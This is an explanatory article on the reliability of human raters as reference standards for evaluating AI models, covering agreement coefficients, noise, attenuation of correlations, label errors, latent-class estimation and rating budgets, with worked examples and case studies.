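# How Reliable Human Judgements and Explanations Are as Standards for Evaluating AI Models

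## What a human reference standard is and how its reliability is measured

Evaluators often assess an AI model by comparing its output with what people judge to be good. In the simplest case, a model answers a question and two people each mark the answer pass or fail. A developer adds the marks to the model's score, and an engineer uses them to check automated grading software. Each mark is a reference standard, meaning a label, rating, ranking or explanation that evaluators treat as correct when assessing a model's output. The people who supply these standards are called raters, and they may be crowd workers or experts.

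*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied how models respond when a user disagrees with them. One expert labelled 320 model responses using a written codebook. A second expert labelled 100 of the same responses without seeing the first expert's labels, so the standard for the other 220 was one person's opinion. The researchers then used the first expert's labels to check an LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs in place of a human rater. The LLM judge labelled the full set.

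A human reference standard can take several forms. A label puts something in a category. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, a classic test of common sense, one question is what was too big when the trophy would not fit in the suitcase, and the label is "trophy". A rating places an output on a scale. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine annotators scored 300 answers by a small language model from 0 to 100. A pairwise preference records which of two outputs a rater likes better. With a rubric, a written list of criteria, the rater decides whether the output meets each criterion or scores the output on each one. A rationale is the passage a person marks, or the text a person writes, as the reason for a label. Researchers use it as the standard when they test a model's explanation as well as its answer.

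Researchers use human judgements and explanations to score models, to train them (by rewarding outputs like the ones raters preferred) and to check LLM judges. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review of how social scientists check measurements made with language models, found that the most common check was comparison with a "gold standard", used in 22 papers. People produced the gold standard in 16 of those papers. Five papers gave no figure for how closely their human coders agreed.

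When several raters judge the same output, researchers have to combine their judgements into one. *SciIntBench* (2026) took the majority label of three annotators on 997 model responses, while Tiwari took the mean of nine scores. A majority does not always exist. In *Gold vs. Translation*, by Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), three annotators chose among four kinds of knowledge that a test question might require, and on 23 of 500 questions each chose a different one. A vote or an average also hides how much the raters disagreed, so researchers have to measure and report disagreement separately.

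### Agreement is not correctness

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when it is repeated with another rater or on another occasion. Validity is how well it captures the quality it is meant to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, illustrates the difference with a thermometer that is perfectly reliable but always wrong, because every reading is two degrees too high.

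Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Precision in the Face of Noise*, Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024) imagine three observers who outline the same tumour on a scan and all leave out the same part. Their outlines match, so any measure of agreement would be high, but a treatment planned from any of them would miss the same tissue. Similarly, graders of a chatbot who share a misconception about a drug will pass an answer that repeats it. A mistake that many raters make in the same direction is a shared error, and adding more raters with the same training does not remove it.

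When an answer is either right or wrong, disagreement between two raters is more informative than agreement. Opposite marks show that one rater is mistaken, but matching marks don't show whether both are right or both are wrong.

To learn whether annotators are correct, researchers need cases where they already know the truth from another source. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment (2026)* used such cases. Two annotators, working blind, judged whether pairs of database entries described the same thing. They scored every matching pair correctly but only 82.7% of the non-matching pairs, for an overall accuracy of 91.3%. The researchers still used the annotators' consensus as the gold standard for three LLM judges, so a judge that repeated the annotators' mistakes would have matched the standard better than one that avoided them.

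Clearer instructions, the usual remedy for disagreement, can raise agreement among raters without making their judgements more correct. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, points out that raters may agree because their guidelines are oversimplified or biased. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) recounts psychiatry's long history with this problem. Because clinicians disagreed, the profession rewrote its diagnostic criteria as explicit decision rules and structured interviews. In the field trials of the DSM-5 manual, agreement beyond chance was still below 0.40 for nine diagnoses, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and critics hold that reliability had stopped being a guide to validity in the process.

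### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of outputs to which two raters give the same label. It flatters them, because two people who mark at random will still coincide some of the time. Chance-corrected coefficients subtract that. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the agreement the raters reached and C is the agreement they would reach by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 when they always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

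Suppose two raters mark 100 outputs. Both pass 85, both fail 5, and they disagree on the other 10, with each rater passing five that the other fails. Agreement is 90%. Each rater has passed 90 outputs and failed 10, so if they had assigned marks at random at those rates, they would both pass an output 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If the labels were evenly balanced, with 45 joint passes, 45 joint fails and the same 10 disagreements, agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.80.

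The skewed labels lower kappa because chance accounts for 82 points of agreement, leaving only 18 in which the raters can show any skill. Their ten disagreements use up more than half of those 18. The lower kappa is informative because, when nearly everything passes, the evidence that raters can tell good outputs from bad ones lies in the few fails. Each rater failed ten outputs, and the other rater failed only five of those ten. Someone who passed all 100 outputs without reading them would also agree with either rater 90% of the time, but with a kappa of 0.

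Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement rather than agreement. It equals 1 − D/E, where D is the observed disagreement and E is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, allows missing ratings, and can treat ratings that are close on a scale as a smaller disagreement than ratings that are far apart. For two raters with complete labels, alpha is close to Cohen's kappa but not identical, although James describes them as equivalent. Alpha calculates expected disagreement from both raters' pooled labels and adjusts for sample size, which gives 0.447 in the first example, compared with 0.444 for kappa.

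Some researchers consider kappa's fall under skewed labels a defect and prefer coefficients that are less affected by skew. Gwet's AC1 estimates less chance agreement as labels become more skewed. Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) fixes chance agreement at one half for a two-way label. The table lists all of these coefficients for the pairs of raters above.

| | Skewed labels | Even labels | One rater passes everything |
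|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

AC1 is slightly higher for the pair in which one rater never looked at the outputs than for the pair in which both did. A high AC1 or PABAK therefore shows that the raters rarely disagreed, which the percentage agreement had already shown, but not whether they could recognise a bad output.

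In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts agreed on 92.6% of labels, but kappa was only 0.067 because almost every label was "correct". The researchers cite a PABAK of 0.853 as a sign of substantial agreement. Disagreements were rare, but there were also few errors on which to test whether the experts notice the same things. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed slightly less often, on 88.9% of labels, but reached a kappa of 0.76. Chance agreement was therefore only about 54%, which means the labels were far more evenly mixed.

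Kappa is also very uncertain when there are few cases of the rare label. Thellmann and colleagues had three people label 100 Danish test questions as culturally sensitive or not, and the majority labelled 97 of them sensitive. All three agreed on 84 questions. Fleiss' kappa, which extends the chance correction to three or more raters, was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.51. Three questions that are not sensitive are too few to show whether the annotators can recognise such questions. It is best to report the percentage agreement, kappa and raw counts together. Verbal grades such as "moderate" and "substantial" add little because, as James notes, researchers do not agree on the thresholds.

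Even a trustworthy kappa can be higher where judgements are less accurate. In the study of database entries, kappa was 0.89 on non-matching pairs, where the annotators made all their mistakes, and 0.73 on true matches, where they made none. Skew may partly explain the lower kappa on true matches, since the annotators gave all of them high scores.

### Ratings, and the average of nine raters

For scores on a scale, reliability measures need to account for how far apart the raters' scores are. Weighted kappa gives two raters partial credit for near agreement. Correlation coefficients show whether raters' scores rise and fall together (Pearson's) or put the outputs in a similar order (Spearman's and Kendall's), but two raters' scores correlate perfectly even if one rater always scores ten points lower. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from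 real differences between the outputs rather than from differences between raters or random error. Consistency versions of the ICC ignore a constant gap between raters, while absolute agreement versions count it as disagreement.

The ICC also comes in a version for one rater and a version for the mean of several, and the two can be far apart. The Spearman–Brown formula connects them. If one rater's scores have reliability r, the mean of k raters has reliability

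R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If nine raters each have a poor reliability of 0.25, the formula gives their mean a reliability of 2.25 / 3, or 0.75, which James reports as a common threshold for strong reliability. Three quarters of the variation in any one rater's scores is error. Someone who reads "0.75" in the paper and hires a single rater to extend the dataset will get scores with a reliability of 0.25.

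The mean score of Tiwari's nine annotators had an ICC of 0.996. Solving the formula for one annotator gives about 0.965, close to the average correlation of 0.967 between pairs, so single raters were also reliable in that study. By contrast, a mean reliability of 0.90 from nine raters would correspond to only 0.50 for one. If the mean score is the standard, its reliability is the relevant figure, but if a model is compared with one person's label on each item, only the single-rater figure applies.

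### Level, pattern and occasion noise

An agreement coefficient measures how much judges disagree but does not identify the sources of their disagreement. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, proposed terms for these sources. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony defines noise as unwanted variability in professional judgements. Kahneman distinguishes this variability in errors from bias, which is the average error, so an error that judges share counts as bias.

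Noise then divides further. Level noise comes from strictness, as when one rater gives lower scores than another across the board. Pattern noise is what remains once strictness is out of the way: one rater punishes a clumsy sentence and forgives an unsupported claim, and another does the reverse, so they differ case by case. Occasion noise is variation within one rater, who scores an answer 70 on Monday and 60 on Thursday. Wahid and colleagues give the arithmetic, in which squares add up:

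total error² = bias² + noise²

noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

If level noise is 6 points and pattern noise is 8, total noise is 10. Training the raters until all were equally strict would reduce it only to 8. Occasion noise is part of pattern noise in this scheme, and a researcher needs the same rater to judge the same output twice to measure it separately. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* notes that medical researchers use older terms for the same ideas. They call consistency between people inter-rater reliability and consistency within one person over time intra-rater reliability.

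In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) applied the scheme to the labels used in AI tests and found enough noise to change a system's measured performance. They calculated level noise by averaging each annotator's labels across the questions and measuring the spread of those averages. For pattern noise, they devised their own measure of how unevenly disagreement is distributed across the questions. As they acknowledge, this measure would be low if annotators disagreed heavily but equally on every question, so their pattern-noise figures are not comparable with figures based on the usual definition.

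Kappa and alpha between raters reflect all three kinds of noise together, while a correlation or an ICC for consistency leaves out level noise. Comparing one rater's repeated judgements isolates occasion noise. None of these measures detects bias that all the raters share, and averaging their judgements does not reduce it. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) models judging panels mathematically. In its model, averaging twelve judges whose individual leanings correlate at 0.9 reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would, but it cuts occasion noise to 0.29 of a single judge's.

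Some variation between raters is not error, which is why Sibony insists on the word "unwanted". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) models a rater who finds more than one option defensible but picks one because the form requires a single answer. Two such raters can read an answer the same way, choose different options and both be right, but an agreement coefficient still counts this as disagreement.

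### Three senses of "dimension"

Judging also gets harder as the rater has more dimensions to consider, and researchers use "dimension" in several senses. A dimension can be a cue, a piece of information that the rater weighs with others to reach a single verdict. Psychologists describe judgement this way in the lens model, where the judge never sees quality directly and has to infer it from cues.

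A dimension can also be a separately scored criterion. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three raters scored each submission from 1 to 5 on each of four rubric dimensions. Or a dimension can be one part of a long output, such as the nodes and edges of a graph that the experts checked in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*.

Whether a rubric's headings are cues to weigh or criteria to score depends on the instructions. Tiwari gave the LLM judges a rubric with five headings, including correctness, relevance and clarity, but asked for only one number from 0 to 100, so the headings were cues. They would have been criteria if Tiwari had asked for a number for each heading.

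## What an imperfect standard does to a model's score

When the reference standard is wrong about an item, a model that answers correctly loses a point, and a model that makes the same mistake gains one. Random mistakes in the standard lower good models' scores and shrink the differences between models. Mistakes that a model shares with the standard do more harm, because they can make a worse model score higher than a better one.

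### The ceiling on a correlation

Suppose a developer has an automatic metric for the quality of summaries and correlates it with human ratings to see how well it works. If the ratings contain random error, the result will be lower than the metric's correlation with quality itself. Statisticians call this attenuation, and classical test theory gives its size:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(metric's reliability × ratings' reliability)

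For a perfect metric, the true correlation and the metric's reliability are both 1. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the metric's observed correlation with them is √0.5, or about 0.71. A reader who did not know the ratings' reliability might mistake this perfect metric for a mediocre one.

*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) defines this ceiling as the correlation between a perfect predictor and the human ratings. It shows that the square of the ceiling estimates the ratings' correlation with a repeat of the same exercise. If a second panel's ratings correlate with the first panel's at 0.64, the ceiling is 0.80.

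The ceiling also depends on the outputs. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives it as

ceiling = √(V / (V + E/n))

where V is the variance in true quality among the outputs, E is the error variance of a single rating, and n is the number of ratings per output. With V at 40, E at 60 and one rating each, the ceiling is 0.63. If the developer drops the weak systems and keeps only good summaries, V might fall to 10, and the ceiling falls to 0.38. The raters are no worse than before, but they now have smaller differences to detect.

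Low ceilings occur in practice. *Can Transformers Smell Like Humans?* (2024), which compares AI models with human ratings of odours, reports an average ceiling of 0.70 on one dataset and 0.28 on another. The models were already close to the ceiling on the second dataset, so their low correlations there are weak evidence against them. However, the ceiling is the average correlation between one participant and the group's mean, so a model that predicted the mean without any one person's quirks could exceed it.

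Researchers can also reverse the attenuation formula, dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling to estimate the true one. An observed correlation of 0.50 against ratings with a reliability of 0.5 becomes 0.71. The result is sensitive to the reliability estimate. With a reliability of 0.3, the corrected value would be 0.91, and with 0.2 it would be 1.12, which is impossible for a correlation. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) had this problem with short questionnaire scales, whose underestimated reliabilities inflated the corrected human correlations.

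The correction assumes that random error is the only thing wrong with the ratings. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) gives a case where this may be false. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 news summaries from 16 systems, and Narayanan had a language model score them too. For coherence, the model's scores correlated at 0.57 with the experts' mean rating and at 0.03 with the crowdworkers'. Both means were reliable (0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers), so correcting for attenuation raises the first correlation only to 0.64 and leaves the second at 0.03.

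The crowd's ratings depended partly on which article a summary came from and hardly at all on which system wrote it, so they were useless for ranking the systems. The experts' mean predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the model did. Narayanan does not conclude that the experts were right, and the panels also worked differently, because the experts saw one another's first-round scores before rating again. But the problem could not be detected from the reliability of 0.83.

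### Scoring against labels that are 90% correct

Accuracy scores need a different calculation. Let a be the model's accuracy and q the reference's. With two possible labels, the model and the reference agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

agreement = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

If q is 0.9, a perfect model scores 0.90, because it disagrees with the reference on every item the reference has wrong. A model that is 90% accurate scores 0.81 + 0.01, or 0.82. The ten-point difference between the two models shrinks to eight points, and every other difference also shrinks by a fifth. The better model still scores higher, but the evaluator needs roughly 50% more items to detect the smaller gap.

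Now let the second model be wrong on exactly the items that the reference has wrong.

| Model | True accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 90% |
| 90% accurate, independent errors | 90% | 82% |
| 90% accurate, copies the reference's mistakes | 90% | 100% |

A model that copies the reference's mistakes can score higher than a more accurate model. Suppose the reference labels 90 of 100 items correctly, so that a perfect model scores 90%. Each mistake that an otherwise perfect model copies lowers its accuracy by one point and raises its score by one point. A model can outscore the perfect one even if it copies only some of the mistakes and makes others of its own. If it gets 84 of the 90 correctly labelled items right, copies eight of the ten mistakes and answers the other two items correctly, its accuracy is 86% but its score is 92%, two points above the perfect model's.

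A model that scores above q, here 90%, must have reproduced some of the reference's mistakes. If it was trained on labels from the same raters, it had ample opportunity to learn them. Evaluators rarely know q, so they tend to interpret the last few points on a benchmark as progress.

Raters may also err more in one direction than the other. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the formula for raters who mark a model's answers correct or incorrect. If s is the share of correct answers that they mark correct, and f is the share of wrong answers that they mark correct,

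observed score = sa + f(1 − a)

Suppose raters recognise 95% of correct answers but also accept 20% of wrong ones. A model with an accuracy of 70% will score 72.5%, and one with an accuracy of 95% will score about 91%. The raters flatter the weaker model and mark down the stronger one. Rearranging the formula recovers the truth:

a = (observed score − f) / (s − f)

For the weaker model, the corrected accuracy is (0.725 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.70. The researcher needs estimates of s and f from another source, and they have to hold for the model under test. If that model's wrong answers are unusually convincing, its f is higher than the estimate and the correction will overestimate its accuracy.

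Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, asked whether agreement alone could show that a model is more accurate than the people who labelled its test. Two annotators agree whenever both are right. If one being right does not make the other less likely to be, both are right at least as often as the product of their accuracies. The square root of the average agreement between pairs is therefore an approximate upper limit on the annotators' average accuracy. If pairs agree 81% of the time, for example, the average accuracy is at most about 90%.

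The second half uses the model's score against the annotators' combined label as a lower limit on the model's accuracy. If that score is above the upper limit on the annotators' accuracy, the model is more accurate than the average annotator. Several models for classifying sentiment and for judging whether one sentence follows from another passed this test.

The lower limit holds only if, when the reference is wrong, the model gives the right label more often than it repeats the reference's error. The copying model always repeats the error, so it would score 100% and appear superhuman even though its accuracy is 90%. Agreement data cannot distinguish shared correct labels from shared errors, because both count as matches.

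There is evidence that label errors lower good models' scores. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021) had people check the answers of systems that link names in a text to database entries. The checkers sometimes preferred a system's answer to the ground truth, but they came from the same crowdworking site as the original annotators, so there is no special reason to trust them more. When *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) accepted corrected labels alongside the originals on one vision benchmark, the best model's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 53.0%. Accepting either label can never lower a score, so the gain doesn't measure how many points models get by reproducing errors in the original labels.

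### What more raters can fix

Random error is the part of the problem that hiring more raters can fix, and the Spearman–Brown formula shows how much each extra rater improves reliability. If one rater's reliability is 0.4, 40% of the variance in a single rating comes from differences between the outputs and 60% is error. Averaging five raters' scores divides the error variance by five, from 60 to 12, and leaves the other 40 unchanged, so reliability rises to 40 / (40 + 12), or 0.77.

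| Raters | Reliability of their mean | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The first few raters bring most of the benefit, and reaching 0.90 takes 14 raters. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), which simulated people marking objects in images, also found steep gains at first and little gain beyond six to eight raters. When the simulated raters were split into two sizeable groups with different conventions, consensus stayed low even with more raters.

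The formula counts anything the raters share as part of the outputs' quality. Suppose that 10 of the 40 points of "real" variance in the example come from a shared liking for long answers, unrelated to quality. As more raters are added, the reliability approaches 1, but the mean rating's correlation with quality approaches only √(30/40), or 0.87. A metric that measured quality perfectly would therefore correlate with the mean rating at no more than 0.87, while a metric that also rewarded length could approach 1.

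Majority voting on labels works in a similar way. If each of three raters errs with probability p, independently of the others, the majority errs with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If three annotators each err independently with probability p = 0.2, their majority vote errs with probability 0.10, about half the rate of a single annotator. But p varies between items, and some questions are so misleading that most people get them wrong. Voting makes the more popular answer more likely to win, so it increases the error on these questions. At p = 0.7, a majority of three errs with probability 0.78, and a majority of five with probability 0.84.

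On a test that mixes ordinary and misleading items, rater errors can favor the less accurate model. Suppose a rater errs with probability 0.1 on each of 90 ordinary items and 0.7 on each of ten misleading ones. One model answers every item correctly. The other answers the ordinary items correctly but gives the popular wrong answer to all ten misleading ones.

| Reference | Its accuracy | Perfect model's score | Misled model's score |
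|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 84% | 84% | 88% |
| Majority of three | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Majority of a very large panel | 90% | 90% | 100% |

Adding raters makes the reference more accurate, but it also widens the misled model's lead from four points to ten. A single rater's errors are partly random, and no model can reliably match the random ones. Voting removes these and leaves the popular mistakes, which look like the safest labels in the dataset because most of the panel agrees on them.

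### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

A majority vote gives a careless rater the same weight as a careful one. Latent-class methods try to do better by estimating each rater's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among raters. The "latent class" is the correct label, which nobody observes.

Three raters are enough to show how this is possible. Suppose they mark outputs pass or fail, and each is equally accurate on good and bad outputs. A agrees with B on 58% of outputs and with C on 58%, while B and C agree on only 52%. Doubling each figure and subtracting one gives 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, which measure agreement above coin-flipping. Now give each rater a skill equal to twice their accuracy minus one, so that guessing is 0 and perfection is 1. If the raters' errors are independent, each pair's figure is the product of the two skills. It follows that

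A's skill² = (0.16 × 0.16) / 0.04 = 0.64

A's skill is 0.8, which means an accuracy of 90%. By the same calculation, B and C each have a skill of 0.2 and an accuracy of 60%. We have to assume that the raters do better than chance, because −0.8 has the same square as 0.8.

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the general method in 1979, applying it to anaesthetists who had assessed the same patients. It handles any number of labels and lets a rater be, say, good at recognising passes and poor at recognising fails. It works in a loop:

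1. Take the majority label on each item as provisionally correct.
2. Count how often each rater gave each label to items of each provisional class. These counts estimate the rater's error rates. Count how common each class is as well.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate, for every item, the probability that each label is correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the estimates settle.

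The result of step 3 can differ from the majority vote. Suppose half of all outputs are good, and A fails an output that B and C pass. If the output is bad, the chance of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If it is good, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. The probability that the output is bad is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%.

Two raters' judgements on one set of items don't provide enough information to estimate how often each rater is wrong. There are five unknowns, namely how common good outputs are and two error rates for each rater, but the table of joint passes and fails gives only three independent figures. In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter found a way around this for medical tests by applying the same two tests to two populations in which the disease was not equally common. The second population adds three more figures and only one more unknown, its own disease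 rate, so there are six figures for six unknowns. Someone evaluating AI models could use outputs from a weak model and a strong model as the two populations. The method requires each rater's error rates to be the same for both models, and they will not be if the strong model's mistakes are harder to spot.

Both methods also require raters' errors to be independent given the truth, meaning that once the correct label is fixed, knowing that one rater got it wrong does not help predict whether another did. Otherwise, the method cannot distinguish agreement due to accuracy from agreement due to a shared misconception. Suppose B and C are still 60% accurate but learned from the same faulty guide and now give identical labels. A still agrees with each of them 58% of the time. A's squared skill becomes (0.16 × 0.16) / 1, so A's estimated accuracy drops from 90% to 58%, while B and C come out at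 100%. The method therefore treats the labels learned from the faulty guide as the truth and rates A, the most accurate rater, as only slightly better than chance.

Real data can produce odd weightings as well. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) tried a related method, Karger's algorithm, on labels from up to 25 crowdworkers per item. The algorithm treated most workers as unreliable and gave most weight to the few who had done the most tasks. Accuracy on the ambiguous cases, measured as agreement with the algorithm's own output from all 25 workers, was close to 90% with ten workers and rose little after that.

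The main alternative is to establish the correct answer for some of the items. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) explains that a researcher who draws those items at random, with known probabilities, can get valid estimates from them alone. These estimates are less precise than they could be because the other labels go unused. If a model gets 90 of 100 checked items right, its score has a margin of error of about six points either way. The approach also requires that someone can determine the correct answer, which is easier for arithmetic than for the quality of an essay.

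### More items or more raters

A fixed budget buys either many items with few raters each or few items with many. If the aim is to estimate a model's average score, and rating errors are independent, sampling theory favours more items. With N items and K raters per item,

error variance of the average = item variance / N + rating variance / (N × K)

The budget fixes N × K, so the second term stays the same however the evaluator divides the ratings. Adding raters per item only reduces N, which enlarges the first term. With an item variance of 400, a rating variance of 600 and 1,000 ratings, the standard error is 1.0 point with one rater on each of 1,000 items and 2.1 points with ten raters on each of 100 items.

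*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. It found that the designs that needed the fewest ratings usually had more than ten raters per item. The researchers fitted a simulator to five sets of human labels, covering toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive text and tweets about jobs. In the simulation, model A answered exactly as the human population would, and model B did the same with some random noise added. The researchers then looked for the smallest number of ratings that would reliably show A to be better, and for the best way to divide those ratings between more items and more raters per item.

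The best number of raters per item depended on the metric. Some metrics compare the whole spread of human answers with the model's, so they treat a 60–40 split as different from a 90–10 split. For total variation, which is one of these metrics, 250 to 1,000 ratings were enough, with 40 to 240 raters per item. For plain accuracy against the most popular label, one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five datasets. With a budget of 2,500 ratings on the toxicity data, model A had the higher accuracy in 86% of simulated tests when one person rated each of 2,500 items, but in only 23% when 250 people rated each of ten items. With that many answers per item, model B's most popular label is usually right too, so the difference between the models disappears.

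Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, draw the same distinction for practitioners. Their main finding, that the usual three to five raters are often too few, applies to evaluators who want a model to reflect the range of human opinion. It is not a reason to use ten raters on questions that have one correct answer.

Some of the winning designs would make strange benchmarks because they contain so few items. With 240 raters per item, a budget of 250 ratings covers one item, and with 120 raters per item, a budget of 1,000 covers eight. So few items are enough in the simulation because model B's noise affects every item. Real models fail on some topics and do well on others, and eight items could easily miss the failures. The researchers lacked the funding to test their designs on newly collected ratings.

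Other work is divided along similar lines. Homan, Korn and colleagues found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that adding raters often mattered more than adding items when the ratings were numerical scores. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) had a different goal, predicting how a panel would label emotions in dialogue, and found that spreading the ratings over more items worked best at all 15 budgets.

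Rating errors are also less independent than these calculations assume, because one person usually rates many items and a strict rater is strict on all of them. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that adding items does nothing if the problem is rater disagreement. That is true of this kind of disagreement, because five people who rate 1,000 items still contribute only five levels of strictness. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on toxicity data in which the same raters had labelled comments in batches of 20. When the simulation kept each batch's raters together, the number of ratings needed to separate two models by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500, but the best number of raters per item was still one. An evaluator in this position needs more raters overall, and can use more by giving each one fewer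 items.

### When experts barely agree

All of these problems appear in *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025), a study of classroom teaching. It used ratings of mathematics lessons in American primary schools by 63 trained raters, who had passed a certification exam and met every two weeks to align their standards. On four criteria, including how well the teacher explained things and dealt with pupils' errors, only 9% to 15% of the variation in ratings reflected lasting differences between teachers. Not all of the rest was rater error, since a teacher may explain well one day and badly the next. But when two raters scored the teacher's explanations in the same lesson, their ratings correlated at only 0.27.

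Hardy compared these raters with two families of language models that rated lesson transcripts. The first was a set of encoders, models that turn text into numerical scores, trained on the human ratings. The second was a GPT model given three different prompts and not trained on those ratings. The encoders' scores correlated better with a randomly chosen human rater's than another human's did on all 13 criteria of the rubric, which made the encoders superhuman by the usual standard.

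Attenuation makes that result less impressive. If two raters correlate at 0.27, a model that predicted their shared judgement perfectly would correlate with one of them at √0.27, or about 0.52. The encoders reached 0.46. A model only has to be less noisy than one person to agree with a human rater better than another person does, and that is easy when people's ratings are this noisy.

Stable differences between teachers also accounted for none of the variation in the encoders' scores for explanations, compared with 15% for human raters. Hardy infers that the encoders had learned speech patterns that go with high ratings but are not specific to good explaining. To check for such spurious agreement, Hardy correlated human and model ratings of different lessons by the same teacher, then corrected for the unreliability of both. In most cases, the encoders' agreement with humans remained after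 this check, and the GPT model's did not.

The correction is imprecise when reliabilities are this low, because it magnifies small differences between observed correlations. For handling pupils' errors, the reliabilities were 0.13 for humans and 0.10 for encoders, so the researcher divides the observed correlation by √(0.13 × 0.10), or 0.11. An observed correlation of 0.11 becomes a perfect 1.0, and one of 0.06 becomes 0.53. Hardy cautions that a corrected value of 1.0 can mean the errors were not random.

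Hardy also fitted a hierarchical rater model, which extends the latent-class idea to scores on a scale. It estimates each lesson's true score and the severity and inconsistency of every rater, human or machine. Hardy then used a decision study to test whether a model is worth adding to a human panel. This method uses the measured sources of variation to predict how dependable ratings would be with other mixes of raters and lessons. Hardy estimated that one administrator who observed two lessons with the encoders' help would produce ratings as dependable as two administrators who each observed five, while adding the GPT model's ratings would make the human ratings less dependable. "Dependable" here means only that the ratings are consistent. Hardy acknowledges that if the human raters shared a bias, a model trained on their ratings would have it too.

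## How often different raters agree

Hardy's trained raters barely agreed about the same mathematics lesson, while Tiwari's nine annotators gave almost identical scores. Both results come from agreement studies, in which several raters judge the same output under the same instructions. Each rater works alone and, ideally, doesn't know which model produced the output. Discussion would spoil the measurement, because people who talk a case over tend to converge. Seeing one another's scores, as Narayanan's experts did, would also spoil it.

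### From near-perfect to near-random agreement

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that OpenAI built from real work in 44 occupations, including slide decks, spreadsheets and design files. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the occupation read the original request, compared unlabelled work by models and by a human professional, and judged which was better. Three experts graded each model's piece, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time.

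Experts could prefer the model's work, prefer the human's or call a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues gave half credit when one expert called a tie and another chose a side, so that 71% is not the share of identical verdicts. Under this scoring, two people choosing between the two pieces by coin flip would reach 50%, and two people picking at random among all three verdicts would reach 56%. The comparisons were also not completely blind, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name and other models had recognisable styles. Experts who spotted a model's work and shared a dislike of it would have agreed for that reason.

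Ties caused even more disagreement in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, by Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026). They had six people compare 120 pairs of model answers, then excluded one annotator who agreed with the other five less than those five agreed among themselves (0.49 against 0.56). The remaining five reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and another chose a side. When both annotators in a pair chose a side, their mean kappa was 0.68. The annotators seldom preferred opposite answers, and differed mainly on how much better one answer had to be for them not to call a tie.

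Excluding an annotator who disagrees with the rest makes a panel look more reliable, whether that person was careless or had different taste, and a low agreement score cannot show which. Casu and colleagues at least report the exclusion, and they also checked the results with all six annotators.

In Tiwari's study, even the two annotators who agreed least had scores that correlated at 0.94. This near-perfect agreement is probably largely due to the model they were rating, a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Half of its answers were no longer than 77 characters, and nine people can easily agree on which of those answers are nonsense.

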